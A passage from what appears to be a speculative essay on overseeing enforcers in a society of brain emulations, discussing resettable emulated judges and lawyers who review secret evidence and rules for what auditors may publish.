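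Resets could help auditors with secrets too. An emulated judge could read the full recipe for a pathogen, decide whether it justified the raid, and then return to its state from before reading it. A copy of the suspect's lawyer could read the secret evidence, argue against it in a closed court, and then be reset in the same way. This would improve on what Kadi had, but the copy could not ask the client about a particular meeting without revealing that the police knew of it. If the suspect were an emulation, a copy of the suspect could hear the evidence and answer it directly. The order would not let that copy leave with what it had learned, so it would have to agree to deletion or remain in custody, and an innocent person might reasonably refuse both.

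The enforcers should not decide which information is too dangerous to publish. The charter could list the kinds of information that auditors must withhold, such as the genetic sequences of pathogens, and leave disputes to a court whose members do not come from the enforcers' templates. Inspection schedules could be made public after the inspections. Auditors should be free to publish the numbers of detainees and active enforcers, and the names of the enforcers' commanders, every day, because these would not help anyone create a plague.
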